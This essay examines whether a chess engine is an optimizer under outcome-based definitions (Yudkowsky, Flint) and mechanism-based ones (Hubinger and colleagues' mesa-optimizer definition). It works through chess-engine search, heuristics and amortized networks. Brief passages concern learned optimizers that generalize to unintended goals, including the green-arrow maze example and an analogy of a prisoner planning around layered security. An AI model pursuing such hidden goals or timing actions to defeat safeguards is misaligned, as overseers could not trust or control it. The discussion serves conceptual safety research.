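# Does a chess engine count as an optimizer, or only a system that can optimize for many things?

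## What is the dispute, and what is inside a chess engine?

In computing and artificial intelligence, the word "optimizer" is used loosely for a system that finds or brings about options that score well by some measure. This measure is called the *objective function*, a rule that gives each option or outcome a score. A route planner that looks for the quickest drive has an objective function, and so does the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. Researchers disagree about where the word applies beyond clear cases like these. Some go by the results a system brings about, others by the mechanism inside it. Some definitions also require that a person could redirect the system toward other objectives without much work.

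Chess engines fit that condition badly. An engine compares moves and picks the ones that lead to good positions, and the best engines beat any human player. But much of a traditional engine's strength comes from facts about chess that have no use elsewhere.

In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, one writer proposed, roughly, that something is an optimizer if it makes it easier to specify systems that do well on many other objectives. Humans qualify under this definition because one can describe a human with different values. A toaster does not, since its mechanism for browning bread contributes almost nothing to any other task.

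A commenter replied that this sounded more like a definition of a "general optimizer". The commenter gave the example of a chess program filled with chess-specific rules of thumb, and perhaps an opening manual. Nobody could easily change such a program to play checkers, backgammon or Go, so it would seem to fail the definition. The commenter asked whether the author meant to exclude it.

The author answered that the chess program need not convert easily into an optimizer for something else; it only has to help someone build one. Someone who wanted a different optimizer could discard the chess rules of thumb, the model of the board and the goal, and keep the planning algorithm. The author allowed that an optimization algorithm with no generality at all might be possible, but could not think how to build one.

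A *narrow optimizer* optimizes in one *domain* (a field of problems with its own objects and rules) and would have to be substantially rebuilt to work in another. A *general optimizer* can take on a wide range of objectives or domains with little change. The commenter objects that the post defines only general optimizers but calls them "optimizers", a name that also covers narrow ones. The author's defence relies on a factual claim about how chess engines work, that they contain a planning part that could be taken out and reused.

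### The parts that hold the chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the chess and shogi versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. For contrast, its methods section briefly lists the components of a traditional engine, Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. The paper adds that other strong chess programs had very similar designs, including Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

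Any such engine needs a *move generator*, which takes a position and lists the legal moves. The move generator is entirely specific to chess and would be no use for Go. It must contain the rules that a pawn may advance two squares from its starting row but only one afterwards, and that castling works differently on the two sides of the board.

Applying the move generator repeatedly produces a *game tree*, which contains the current position, the positions one move away, the positions after each reply, and so on. Susan Epstein's *Game Playing: The Next Moves* (1999) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per chess position, so two moves by each side lead to about 1.5 million positions. Following every line to the end of the game is infeasible. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the full tree at about 10^47 positions, which a computer checking one per nanosecond would need 10^38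 seconds to get through.

So the engine stops after a limited number of moves and estimates. The *evaluation function* does the estimating: it takes a position and returns a number for how good it is, without looking further ahead. In the traditional design it is a weighted sum,

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where s is the position, each f measures one feature of it, and each c is the weight of that feature. Suppose one feature is the surplus of pawns, with a weight of 100, and another the surplus of queens, with a weight of 900. A player who is a queen up and two pawns down then gets 900 − 200 = 700 from these two terms. Stockfish in 2016 had many more terms, among them the safety of the king, the structure of the pawns, trapped pieces and the possession of both bishops. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. As Plaat remarks, code that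 assigns 900 points to a queen is of no use in checkers, which has no queens.

The evaluation function is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that saves search effort but can be wrong. It differs from the objective of the game, though the two are easy to confuse. The rules of chess score only finished games, as a win, a draw or a loss, while the evaluation function scores positions in the middle of play. Epstein distinguishes a perfect evaluation function, which ranks all positions in their true order, from a heuristic one, which approximates that order. A chess engine has only the heuristic kind for most positions. At each move, it therefore directly maximizes an estimate that its builders hope correlates with winning.

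An engine may also store moves that it can play without searching. An *opening book* contains moves for the start of the game. An *endgame table* contains the best move for every arrangement of a few pieces. Its makers find these moves by working backwards from finished positions. The tables that Silver and colleagues describe cover all positions with up to six pieces, and some with seven.

These tables are the least portable parts of a chess engine, though other games have tables of the same kind. Chinook, the program that became world checkers champion in 1994, had an opening book of 80,000 positions and an endgame table of about 443 billion, according to Epstein. The method of working backwards works for both chess and checkers, but no entry in one game's table can be used in the other's.

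An engine playing from such a table looks up its move without comparing any moves. If someone could fill in a table for all of chess, a program using it would play perfectly without ever searching.

### The part that does not

*Search* means generating candidate options, scoring them and choosing among them while the program runs. The basic method for two-player games is minimax. The evaluation function scores the positions at the edge of the tree of possible moves, and minimax carries those scores back to the current position. It takes the highest value among the available moves when the engine is to move and the lowest when the opponent is, because it assumes the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the engine.

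Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Say the engine has two moves to compare, A and B.

- Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the engine. The opponent will choose the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3.
- The first reply to move B leads to a position worth 2. The opponent can hold the engine to 2 there, so B is worth 2 at most.

The engine already has a move worth 3, so it can drop B without examining B's other replies. The opponent would not choose a reply worth 100, and a reply worth −100 would only make B worse. Alpha-beta skips only branches that, like these, cannot affect the value at the root. It is named after the two bounds that it carries through the tree. Alpha is the score that the engine can already secure (3 in the example), and beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent.

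How much alpha-beta reduces the search depends on the order in which it examines the moves. Plaat gives a small tree with three moves and three replies to each. The replies are worth 6, 1 and 2 after the first move, 3, 4 and 2 after the second, and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. The moves are therefore worth 1, 2 and 1, and the engine should play the second. If alpha-beta follows the order given, it examines seven of the nine end positions, because it can abandon only the third move early. If it starts with the second move and then examines the strongest reply to each of the others first, it needs only five.

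Five is the minimum for this tree. For a tree of width w and depth d, the fewest end positions an engine must check to settle the value is w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ten moves at every turn and a depth of six, the engine may need to check as few as 1,999 of the million end positions. In practice, good move ordering lets an engine look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

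Nothing in this procedure is specific to chess. It needs a list of successor positions and a number for each position where it stops, and it works the same way whatever game they come from. Plaat's teaching version of plain minimax is under twenty lines of Python and doesn't refer to pieces or squares. The LessWrong author proposed to keep this planning algorithm, and was right that it can be separated from the rest of the engine.

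Alpha-beta suits games in which two opponents take turns and both can see the whole position. Of the commenter's three games, checkers fits this description best. Go formally fits it too, but has so many possible moves that deep search of this kind is impractical. Backgammon uses dice, which Epstein estimates raise the number of continuations at each turn to about 400. That rules out searching in the style of Deep Blue.

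### Shortcuts that are hard to classify

A bare alpha-beta search with a decent evaluation function would still play far below championship level. The rest of the strength comes from a layer of shortcuts that order the moves, cut off unpromising branches and extend critical ones. Silver and colleagues list more than a dozen, among them these:

| Shortcut | What it does | What it takes from chess |
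|---|---|---|
| Transposition table | Stores the value of a position for reuse when another order of moves leads to it | Nothing, beyond a way to recognise equal positions |
| Iterative deepening | Runs a shallow search first and uses the result to order moves for a deeper one | Nothing |
| Killer heuristic | Tries early a move that has just refuted a similar line | No chess terms in the rule itself |
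| Capture ordering | Tries the most profitable captures first | The values of the pieces |
| Quiescence search | Searches on past the depth limit until captures and checks have played out | Captures and checks |
| Futility pruning | Skips a branch whose score is too low to recover | A limit on how far the evaluation can change |
| Null-move pruning | Supposes that the player passes, and skips the branch if the position is still good enough | The assumption that passing is nearly always worse than moving |

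The killer heuristic shows how unclear the boundary is between general and domain-specific techniques. Silver and colleagues count it among the techniques that do not depend on the domain, while Plaat marks it as domain specific in a similar list. The heuristic is general in the sense that it can be stated without naming a piece, but it helps only in games like chess, where a strong reply in one line tends to be strong in neighbouring lines too.

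Null-move pruning is a clearer example. It could be programmed for any turn-based game, but it would be unreliable in games where having to move is often a disadvantage. Chess players call that situation *zugzwang*. It occasionally arises in chess, so engines include a check that turns null-move pruning off when zugzwang seems likely.

"Chess-specific" covers two kinds of code. Some code, like the table of piece values, refers to chess objects and would be meaningless elsewhere. Other code refers to nothing in chess and would run in another game, but would work badly there because that game behaves differently. Someone reusing an engine's code for another game would notice the piece values at once, but might discover the second kind only when the new program played badly.

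Hand-coded programs like the one in the commenter's example are now partly historical. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the Stockfish team removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation and relied entirely on neural networks to evaluate positions. Version 19, from 2026, is again at the top of the engine championships. Its network takes in features built around pairs of pawns, and the developers trained it on hundreds of billions of chess positions. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search. Most of its chess knowledge is now in numbers found by training instead of rules a programmer can read, but that knowledge is no more useful for checkers than the rule that a queen is worth 900 points.

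### Three questions in one

The structure of a chess engine partly supports both sides of the exchange. The planning algorithm is separable, as the post's author supposed, but it is a small part of the whole. Plaat notes that the teams behind Deep Blue and Chinook spent years refining their heuristics, while the core of the search fits on a page. Silver and colleagues take a view close to the commenter's, writing that such systems "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort".

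It does not follow that these systems fail to optimize, because optimizing and being redirectable are different things, though the commenter and the author never quite separate them. Whether a program optimizes depends on what it is doing now, with the objective it has, and not on whether somebody could make it into a different program that optimizes for something else. The commenter takes it as fairly obvious that the chess program optimizes and concludes that a test of redirection must be testing for something more. The author softens the test, asking only that the program's parts help in building a system with another objective, rather than that the program be easy to convert. But this still makes the answer about the present program depend on how useful its parts are for other purposes.

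The two can differ sharply. In another LessWrong thread, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one participant calls the definition of "optimizer" something of an open research question and suggests treating it as a matter of degree. A system is more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and despite obstacles. The participant therefore ranks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, above a language model that has had only its basic training on text, because AlphaGo always plays to win, while the language model will do radically different things if the prompt changes. The order would surely be reversed by the standard of redirection, because a new prompt is enough to give the language model a new task, while AlphaGo only plays Go.

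People want a definition of "optimizer" largely to help them judge which systems are worth worrying about. A follow-up post by the same author, *a new definition of optimizer*, suggests that the main use of a formal definition may be to detect optimizers that arise unplanned inside trained models. But the post then plays down the importance of the label. Optimizers matter because they can become very useful or dangerous, and one could look for those properties directly. Its example is an advanced alien drone that takes over worlds by reflex alone, which would not be an optimizer under the post's definition but would be just as dangerous as one. A chess engine, by contrast, may search tens of millions of positions a second for the strongest move, but only a game of chess is at stake.

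## Is a chess engine an optimizer if what matters is the result it brings about?

Under an *outcome-based definition*, whether something is an optimizer depends only on the results it brings about. For a chess engine, those results are what happens on the board, so it doesn't matter how much of the engine is specific to chess, or whether a given move comes from search or from a stored table.

### Yudkowsky's measure

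Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, set out an influential account of this kind in two posts from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. The other is a measure over the space of possible outcomes, which in the simplest case just means counting them. To score a result, one counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and divides by the number of all outcomes. The fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the *optimization power* in bits:

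optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Each extra bit of optimization halves the size of the target. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits, since 2^20 is a little over a million. The result doesn't have to be the best possible to score well. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars could exist, but almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a car. Likewise, a chess engine can score well without playing perfectly.

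The engine's score depends on which outcomes are counted. If the outcomes are the three possible results of a game, weighted equally, a win scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, a draw scores 0.6 and a loss scores zero. That seems very low for a program that beat the world champion. If the outcomes are instead all the sequences of moves the engine could have chosen, with 35 legal moves at each of 40 turns, an engine that always picks the single best move selects one sequence out of 35^40, which scores about 205 bits. If three moves were equally good at every turn, the same play would score about 142. The score could also be based on how often a player who moves at random would beat the same opponent. If that happened once in a billion games, the engine's win would score 30 bits, and a win against a stronger opponent would score more.

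Yudkowsky's definition does not specify which of these spaces to use. One commenter objected that many search spaces have no limit, and that enlarging a space need not make a problem any harder. Another proposed comparing optimizers only over a shared class of spaces. That would allow ranking two chess engines that face the same opponents, but not ranking a chess engine against a program for designing bridges. The choice of space matters less for deciding whether a chess engine is an optimizer at all, because a winning engine gets a positive score in each of them.

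Bits also add up over independent tasks, so ten wins at 1.6 bits each make 16 bits. A commenter found this odd, since a machine would seem to grow more powerful each time it solved the same puzzle again. The commenter suggested calling the total "pressure" and using "power" for the expected number of bits per attempt. If the possible results are win, draw and loss, an engine that wins nine games in ten and draws the other would then have a power of about 1.5 bits.

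### Knowing the result but not the moves

A high score is not enough, because any result scores highly under some ranking. Yudkowsky therefore adds that it is useful to regard a process as optimizing when we can predict what will happen better from its goals than from its exact internal state. Someone playing Deep Blue can be fairly sure that Deep Blue will win, but cannot foresee the moves or the final position. To predict where billiard balls will stop, however, we normally have to work out every collision.

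In the first comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that any behaviour might count as optimizing some preference unless something narrows down the possible preferences. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences attributed to a system have to yield predictions in advance. They often can, because most things that people find it useful to call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them.

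Yudkowsky also argues, in terms of message length, that attributing a goal to something is useful if stating the goal shortens the full description of what it does. If we suppose that a mind wanted the exact sequence produced by 30 coin flips, the result scores 30 bits. But specifying that sequence also takes 30 bits, so supposing the goal doesn't shorten the description. By contrast, "the engine tries to give checkmate" is short and helps predict how every game the engine plays will end.

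There must also be no better description of the system that leaves out goals. For example, we can explain a coin that always lands heads without saying it has a goal. Yudkowsky concedes that this condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could treat even a human brain as a set of moving parts. By the same reasoning, a chess engine would be just a mechanism to anyone who could predict all its moves. Its programmers generally can't do this, because even after reading all the source code they have to run the program to find out what it will play.

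In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky says that people find it more natural to speak of optimized performance over many problems than on a single one, because stating the goal of a single problem may take at least as many words as stating the output. A list of moves is the shortest description of a machine that replays one won game, but a single goal covers all the new positions a real engine faces. The account therefore favours systems that can handle variety, and chess alone provides more than enough of it.

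### The program that cannot lose at checkers

The comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* include a dispute about a checkers program, which is even narrower than a chess engine. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a solution to the game, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions and ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. More than 200 processors were working on the problem at the peak in 1992, according to *Checkers Solved*, a set of seminar slides (Jaeger, 2019). Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that the 18-year task ended on April 27, 2007, when the program traced the last branches.

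Jaeger distinguishes three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also supplies a strategy for achieving that result, and a strong solution does this for every position. Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers.

The program came up a year later in an exchange between Yudkowsky and a commenter called David, who wanted the measure to reflect how hard a landscape is to search. Yudkowsky answered that hardness depends on the searcher, and that a far superior mind might find chess trivial. By that argument, Yudkowsky added, playing checkers "requires no optimization power", because the new program solves it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another commenter, Tim, objected that a known solution does not show that no optimization went into producing it, and that it would be strange if a problem stopped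 being an optimization problem once somebody had solved it.

In a later comment that is evidently also his, Yudkowsky calls the checkers solver an optimization process, and the most powerful possible one for checkers from the normal starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient. He calls its determinism "entirely irrelevant". Both of the opposing statements therefore seem to be Yudkowsky's. The first was his view of where David's argument led, and Tim mistook it for Yudkowsky's own position.

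The later statement fits the measure better, because the formula doesn't depend on how a process finds its outcome. It also shows that the number of bits may be a poor measure of skill. The solver is the most powerful checkers player only in the sense that no player could do better. Against a perfect opponent it can only draw, which is worth 0.6 bits when the three results have equal weight.

The solver's strength also doesn't come from a breadth of ability. Scientific American quotes Campbell, an IBM researcher, who considers it "comparatively dumb" next to chess programs like Deep Blue, which use many rules of thumb. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from game programs that heavy search can produce high-quality play with very little game-specific knowledge.

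Yudkowsky can call a chess engine an optimizer because he reserves the word "intelligence" for systems with a wider range. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means dividing optimization power by the resources used. This partly answers an objection from the comments on *Optimization*, that with unlimited time and computing power, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. "Cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in many different fields. When the commenter Roko pressed this point, Yudkowsky agreed that the ability helps to distinguish humans and natural selection from the narrow AI programs of the day, but he did not think it challenged the criterion of optimization.

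In this vocabulary, Deep Blue is a powerful optimization process with little or no intelligence. Yudkowsky used "intelligence" to mean something broader than optimization, years before the LessWrong commenter made nearly the same distinction by treating a "general optimizer" as more than an optimizer.

### Flint's basins of attraction

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint also looks at where things end up, but focuses on how robustly they get there rather than how improbable the result is. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move into a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint acknowledges that this is close to the idea of an attractor in the mathematics of dynamical systems.

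One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and adjusts the guess in small steps to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can store. It is actually smaller, because a negative guess leads to minus the square root of two and a guess of zero stops the program at once, but it is still much larger than the target.

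We can apply the definition to chess by treating the engine, the board, the opponent and whoever moves the pieces as the system. The target set contains the positions in which the engine has given checkmate. If somebody shifts one of the engine's bishops by two squares or removes a pawn in the middle of a game, the engine lists the legal moves in the new position at its next turn and searches again, regardless of how the position came about. If it was much stronger than its opponent, it will probably still win.

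If the engine loses its queen, it probably won't win, at least against a strong opponent. In Flint's terms, the disturbance has pushed the system out of its basin. Against a beginner, the engine might win even without the queen, so the width of the basin depends on the opponent as well as the engine. The opponent's ordinary moves are disturbances too, and the engine deals with them in the same way.

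An engine's stored knowledge also varies in robustness. An opening book has no entry for a position that somebody has rearranged by hand, so the engine carries on by searching. A machine that could only replay a memorized game would fail at the first unexpected reply. An endgame table, however, lets an engine continue from any arrangement of the last few pieces without searching. Flint's definition can therefore distinguish competent play from repetition, but not looking up a good move from working one out.

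The checkers solution is the most powerful possible optimizer for the game by Yudkowsky's standard, but by Flint's it may be less robust than an ordinary checkers program that searches afresh from any position. It is a weak solution, so it guarantees nothing in positions that its own strategy would never allow, and someone rearranging the pieces could easily create such a position.

Flint calls the degree to which a system divides into an optimizing part and a part being optimized its *duality*. A chess engine and its board divide cleanly. Flint observes that such systems tend to tolerate changes to the part being optimized but break after small changes to the optimizing part, and one wrong bit in an engine's code may stop it from playing. A tree is at the other extreme, since it can grow back from its stump and no single part of it makes the rest grow. Flint therefore prefers to speak of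 optimizing systems, and warns that the question of whether some component is "an optimizer" will not always have an answer.

*Optimizer*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, offers a way to decide which part of a system to call the optimizer. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, that is good evidence for crediting the region. Replacing the engine with a program that moves at random removes the tendency to win, so by this test the engine is the optimizer. But the test would also credit the power cable, since the engine can't win without it. Flint makes a similar complaint about asking whether a car's fuel pump is what really moves the car.

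Flint does not require generality either. Optimizing systems differ in how easily they can be given a new target, but under Flint's definition even one that is very hard to retarget can qualify. A reviewer, in a critical review posted below the essay, argues that the definition therefore misses what matters most about AI. The reviewer defines agency as optimization plus learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and identifies this with Yudkowsky's "cross-domain". But the reviewer still attributes generality to agency, not to optimization itself.

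### Bottle caps, balls and toasters

Neither account has become standard. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and it lists finding one among the group's core problems. This is difficult largely because proposed definitions also cover objects that don't seem to optimize anything.

The standard example is a bottle cap, which the AI researcher Daniel Filan used against definitions that compare the world with a system to the world without it. The cap keeps water in the bottle that could otherwise go anywhere. Yudkowsky's formula alone would give it a very high score. If 100 water molecules were each equally likely to be inside or outside, keeping them all inside would score 100 bits, about sixty times as much as a chess win on the three-result count. The extra condition about descriptions excludes the cap, because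 "a rigid lid" explains everything it does. Flint's definition excludes it for different reasons: the water starts and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return.

Filan later described the opposite failure, where such definitions leave out an optimizer, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In his example, Filan is playing Go and trying hard to win. Without his knowledge, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, yet he is plainly not optimizing to lose. The same could be true of a chess engine with a stronger engine as its backup.

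Whether this counts against Yudkowsky's measure depends on the baseline. A later LessWrong rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power* summarises the measure as how improbable the goal would be without the process, so by that version the weaker engine has almost no power. The original post compares the result with a random pick from the space of outcomes, so the engine still gets 1.6 bits for a win, whichever engine would have replaced it. Filan thinks Flint's definition also gives the right answer, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than the player.

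Both accounts count a chess engine as an optimizer, but they differ on a ball rolling into a valley. The ball comes to rest at the lowest point wherever it starts, even if it is pushed on the way. Flint considers it an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier on the slope would stop it, whereas a robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Dovetail's researchers also accept such cases, which they call "boring" optimization. Yudkowsky sees no reason to mention goals, since "it rolls downhill" predicts both the path and the result.

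The toaster, which *a new definition of optimizer* excludes because so little of it would help in building anything else, meets some result-based definitions better than others. Evenly browned bread is rare among the possible states of a slice, so the toaster earns some bits of optimization, but its heating element and timer explain what it does without any mention of goals. Whether it meets Flint's definition depends on the toaster. One with a simple timer gives the same two minutes of heat to a frozen slice and to one that is already brown, without correcting for the difference. A toaster that sensed the colour of the bread and stopped at the right shade would arguably be an optimizing system, though it would be no easier to turn into anything else.

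Hanson worries that any outcome can be called a target. *Defining optimization* compares this to the fact that some utility function fits any sequence of choices, and does not consider it a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it. Requiring robustness to disturbances helps. If someone nudges a billiard ball while the others are moving, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concludes that the table has no target set. But this rules out only narrow targets. Friction brings the balls to rest from any starting motion, with or without a nudge, so the set of all arrangements in which every ball is still seems to meet Flint's definition.

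Chess has the same problem. Two players who move at random will also finish the game eventually, because the rules force a draw if nothing else ends it. "The game is over" is therefore a very robust target, but neither player deserves credit for reaching it. The definition gives a sensible result only if we choose "the engine wins" as the target. A commenter on Filan's Go example suggests attributing to a system only goals that are simple to state in some background language. Winning is simple to state in a language that already contains the rules of chess. In a language that describes only the positions of pieces of wood, the goal would have to include the rules, which would make it much longer to state. This longer statement would still make a description of thousands of games much shorter, though it would save little in describing a single game.

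## Is it an optimizer if what matters is that it searches?

Under a *mechanism-based definition*, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside. The best-known such definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It says that a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents.

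### Checking the engine against the definition

A classical chess engine meets every part of this definition. While choosing a move, the program searches internally through the legal moves or, further down the tree, through plans that include an answer to each of the opponent's replies. Minimax picks the option with the highest score, which comes from a function written out in the program's code.

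The objective might be either the rule that scores finished games or the evaluation function that scores positions along the way. Both are explicit. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which set out the classical design, combines them in a single weighted sum, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for losing it.

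An objective can be explicit without being labelled as one. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described a badly written maze program to Evan Hubinger. Its "utility" variable holds the length of the path, and its "maximizer" actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what the variable names suggest. By the same reasoning, a chess engine with one sign reversed in its code would be optimizing for bad positions, whatever its programmer had called the function.

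The definition does not require the engine to play well either. Suppose an engine looks only one move ahead and uses Shannon's formula. It will take a defended pawn with its queen, because the position after the capture scores a point higher, and lose the queen on the next turn. Shannon warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions, when no exchange is under way. This engine would lose to any competent player and score few bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But it searches for high-scoring options, so Hubinger and colleagues would have to count it as an optimizer.

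The definition requires the system to have an objective, but nobody has to be able to replace that objective or use the search for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best programs for Go, chess and shogi as cases where programmers deliberately built an optimizer by hard-coding a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores the most promising branches of the game tree more deeply. The LessWrong commenter's chess program, which is full of chess-specific rules of thumb, therefore qualifies as long as it also searches, but it wouldn't if it consisted only of those rules.

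### Why look inside?

Hubinger and colleagues want to separate systems that optimize from systems that something else has optimized. For example, the bottle cap's designer did the searching, and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a further reason, which is that programs that behave identically in training may act very differently in new situations. If the training mazes are all small and have a green arrow at the exit, a program that heads for exits will behave the same as one that heads for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, they will go to different places. Similarly, a program that searches for ways to reach an objective may have made the same moves so far as one that uses a collection of heuristics. Their past behaviour cannot distinguish them, though they may act very differently later.

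Hubinger also wants to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training tends to favour some internal structures, such as simple ones, over others, so the estimate requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers can say little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points and said he had "no idea" how often trained networks are optimizers in this sense.

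This difficulty does not arise for a classical chess engine, because anyone can read the source code and find the search. The definition is easiest to apply to handwritten programs, although it was devised for trained networks, which a later section discusses.

### Is a chess engine a clearer case than a person?

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a *learned optimizer*, one that arises inside a trained model, and they use humans, whom evolution produced, as an analogy. Matthew Barnett's post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans clearly fail the definition. He says that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics have ruled out most options before any selection takes place. He also sees little reason to think that the brain compares those few alternatives using an explicit objective function. If he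 is right, a chess engine is a clearer example of an optimizer than a human chess player.

Even human chess may involve less search than one would expect. *Reasoning is not search* describes a combination its author played in an online game while short of time and behind in material. At each step, the author worked out what the next move had to achieve, such as cutting the enemy queen off from a particular square, and then looked for a move that did it. A commenter replied that alpha-beta search doesn't need a large tree either if it considers the best moves first. The author answered that engines still search vastly more than people do, because people can narrow the options using features specific to the problem.

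In one of several objections to Barnett's post, a commenter argued that the planners of the September 11 attacks must have compared plans by how well they served a goal. Barnett accepted that such deliberate planning might count, but had in mind more typical behaviour, such as walking, looking for food or talking to people. On AXRP, Hubinger similarly conceded that people clearly search and plan at least some of the time, though searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation. Hubinger considers people "relatively non-central" examples of optimizers.

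Another commenter asked how much of a system's behaviour has to come from search, and imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape, yet he is nearly as great a risk to the prison as Alice. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has a one in 100,000 chance of finding all five open at once, while Bob can plan for a moment when they all fail together.

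A chess engine with an opening book resembles Bob, since it may play its first ten moves from the book and search for the rest. Calling the whole program an optimizer makes more sense than saying it becomes one on move eleven, because search determines a substantial part of what it does. By that standard, most people are optimizers too.

Barnett calls an objective explicit only if someone could easily extract its content. This seems too strict, because present-day Stockfish would fail. Its evaluation function is a neural network, and nobody can tell from the weights what makes it score a position highly. By this standard, Stockfish would have become less of an optimizer when its developers removed the handwritten evaluation. It seems more reasonable to require that an identifiable part of the system does the scoring. Stockfish has such a part, since a programmer can give its network any position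 and get a number back. Whether the brain has one is an open question, so the engine remains the clearer case for now.

### Searching now and having searched before

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge offers a way to describe systems that rely only partly on search. A *direct* optimizer works out an answer in each new situation by comparing the options available there. An *amortized* optimizer uses a function fitted earlier to a large set of solved examples. The word comes from accounting, where it describes a cost spread over time. Building the function takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

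For chess, we can write the direct method as

move(s) = the legal move a with the highest value V(s, a),

where the engine calculates V by searching from the position s. The amortized method has two stages. First, someone collects positions s₁, s₂, … with good moves a₁, a₂, … and adjusts the settings φ of a function f until f(s₁), f(s₂), … match those moves as closely as possible. During a game, the program then plays f(s) without any further search.

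With unlimited computing power, direct optimization finds the best move from the rules of the game alone. But more computing power only brings an amortized optimizer closer to the pattern in its examples, which may not contain the best move. Conjecture notes that such a program would have to see millions of chess games.

Chess engines combine both methods. The tree search is direct optimization, while the opening book stores the results of earlier optimization by the players and programs that analysed the openings. The book is cruder than the fitted functions Millidge has in mind, because it covers only the positions stored in it, while a function can give an answer for positions that were not among its examples. An endgame table also stores results, from a one-time exhaustive calculation.

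The evaluation function lies in between. Shannon's point values summarize what strong players had learned from many games. The neural network that the Stockfish team introduced in 2020 is more directly connected with earlier search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". The network condenses the results of many past searches into a quick estimate, which the engine uses inside a new search. In a test of 60,000 fast games against the handwritten evaluation, with alpha-beta search on both sides, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a score of 63% if draws count as half.

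In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish's judgements, to test how far stored results can replace search. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory alone cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

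The network was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero's value network, which was rated 1992 when it picked the move with the best estimate and 2470 when it guided a tree search. Their own program sometimes failed to win from winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. In such positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves.

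Strong human players also rely on stored results when they have no time for a proper search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who plays by heuristics shaped by years of searching with more time. It concludes that the move approximates the result of optimization, although the grandmaster is not optimizing at that moment.

### A table of every position

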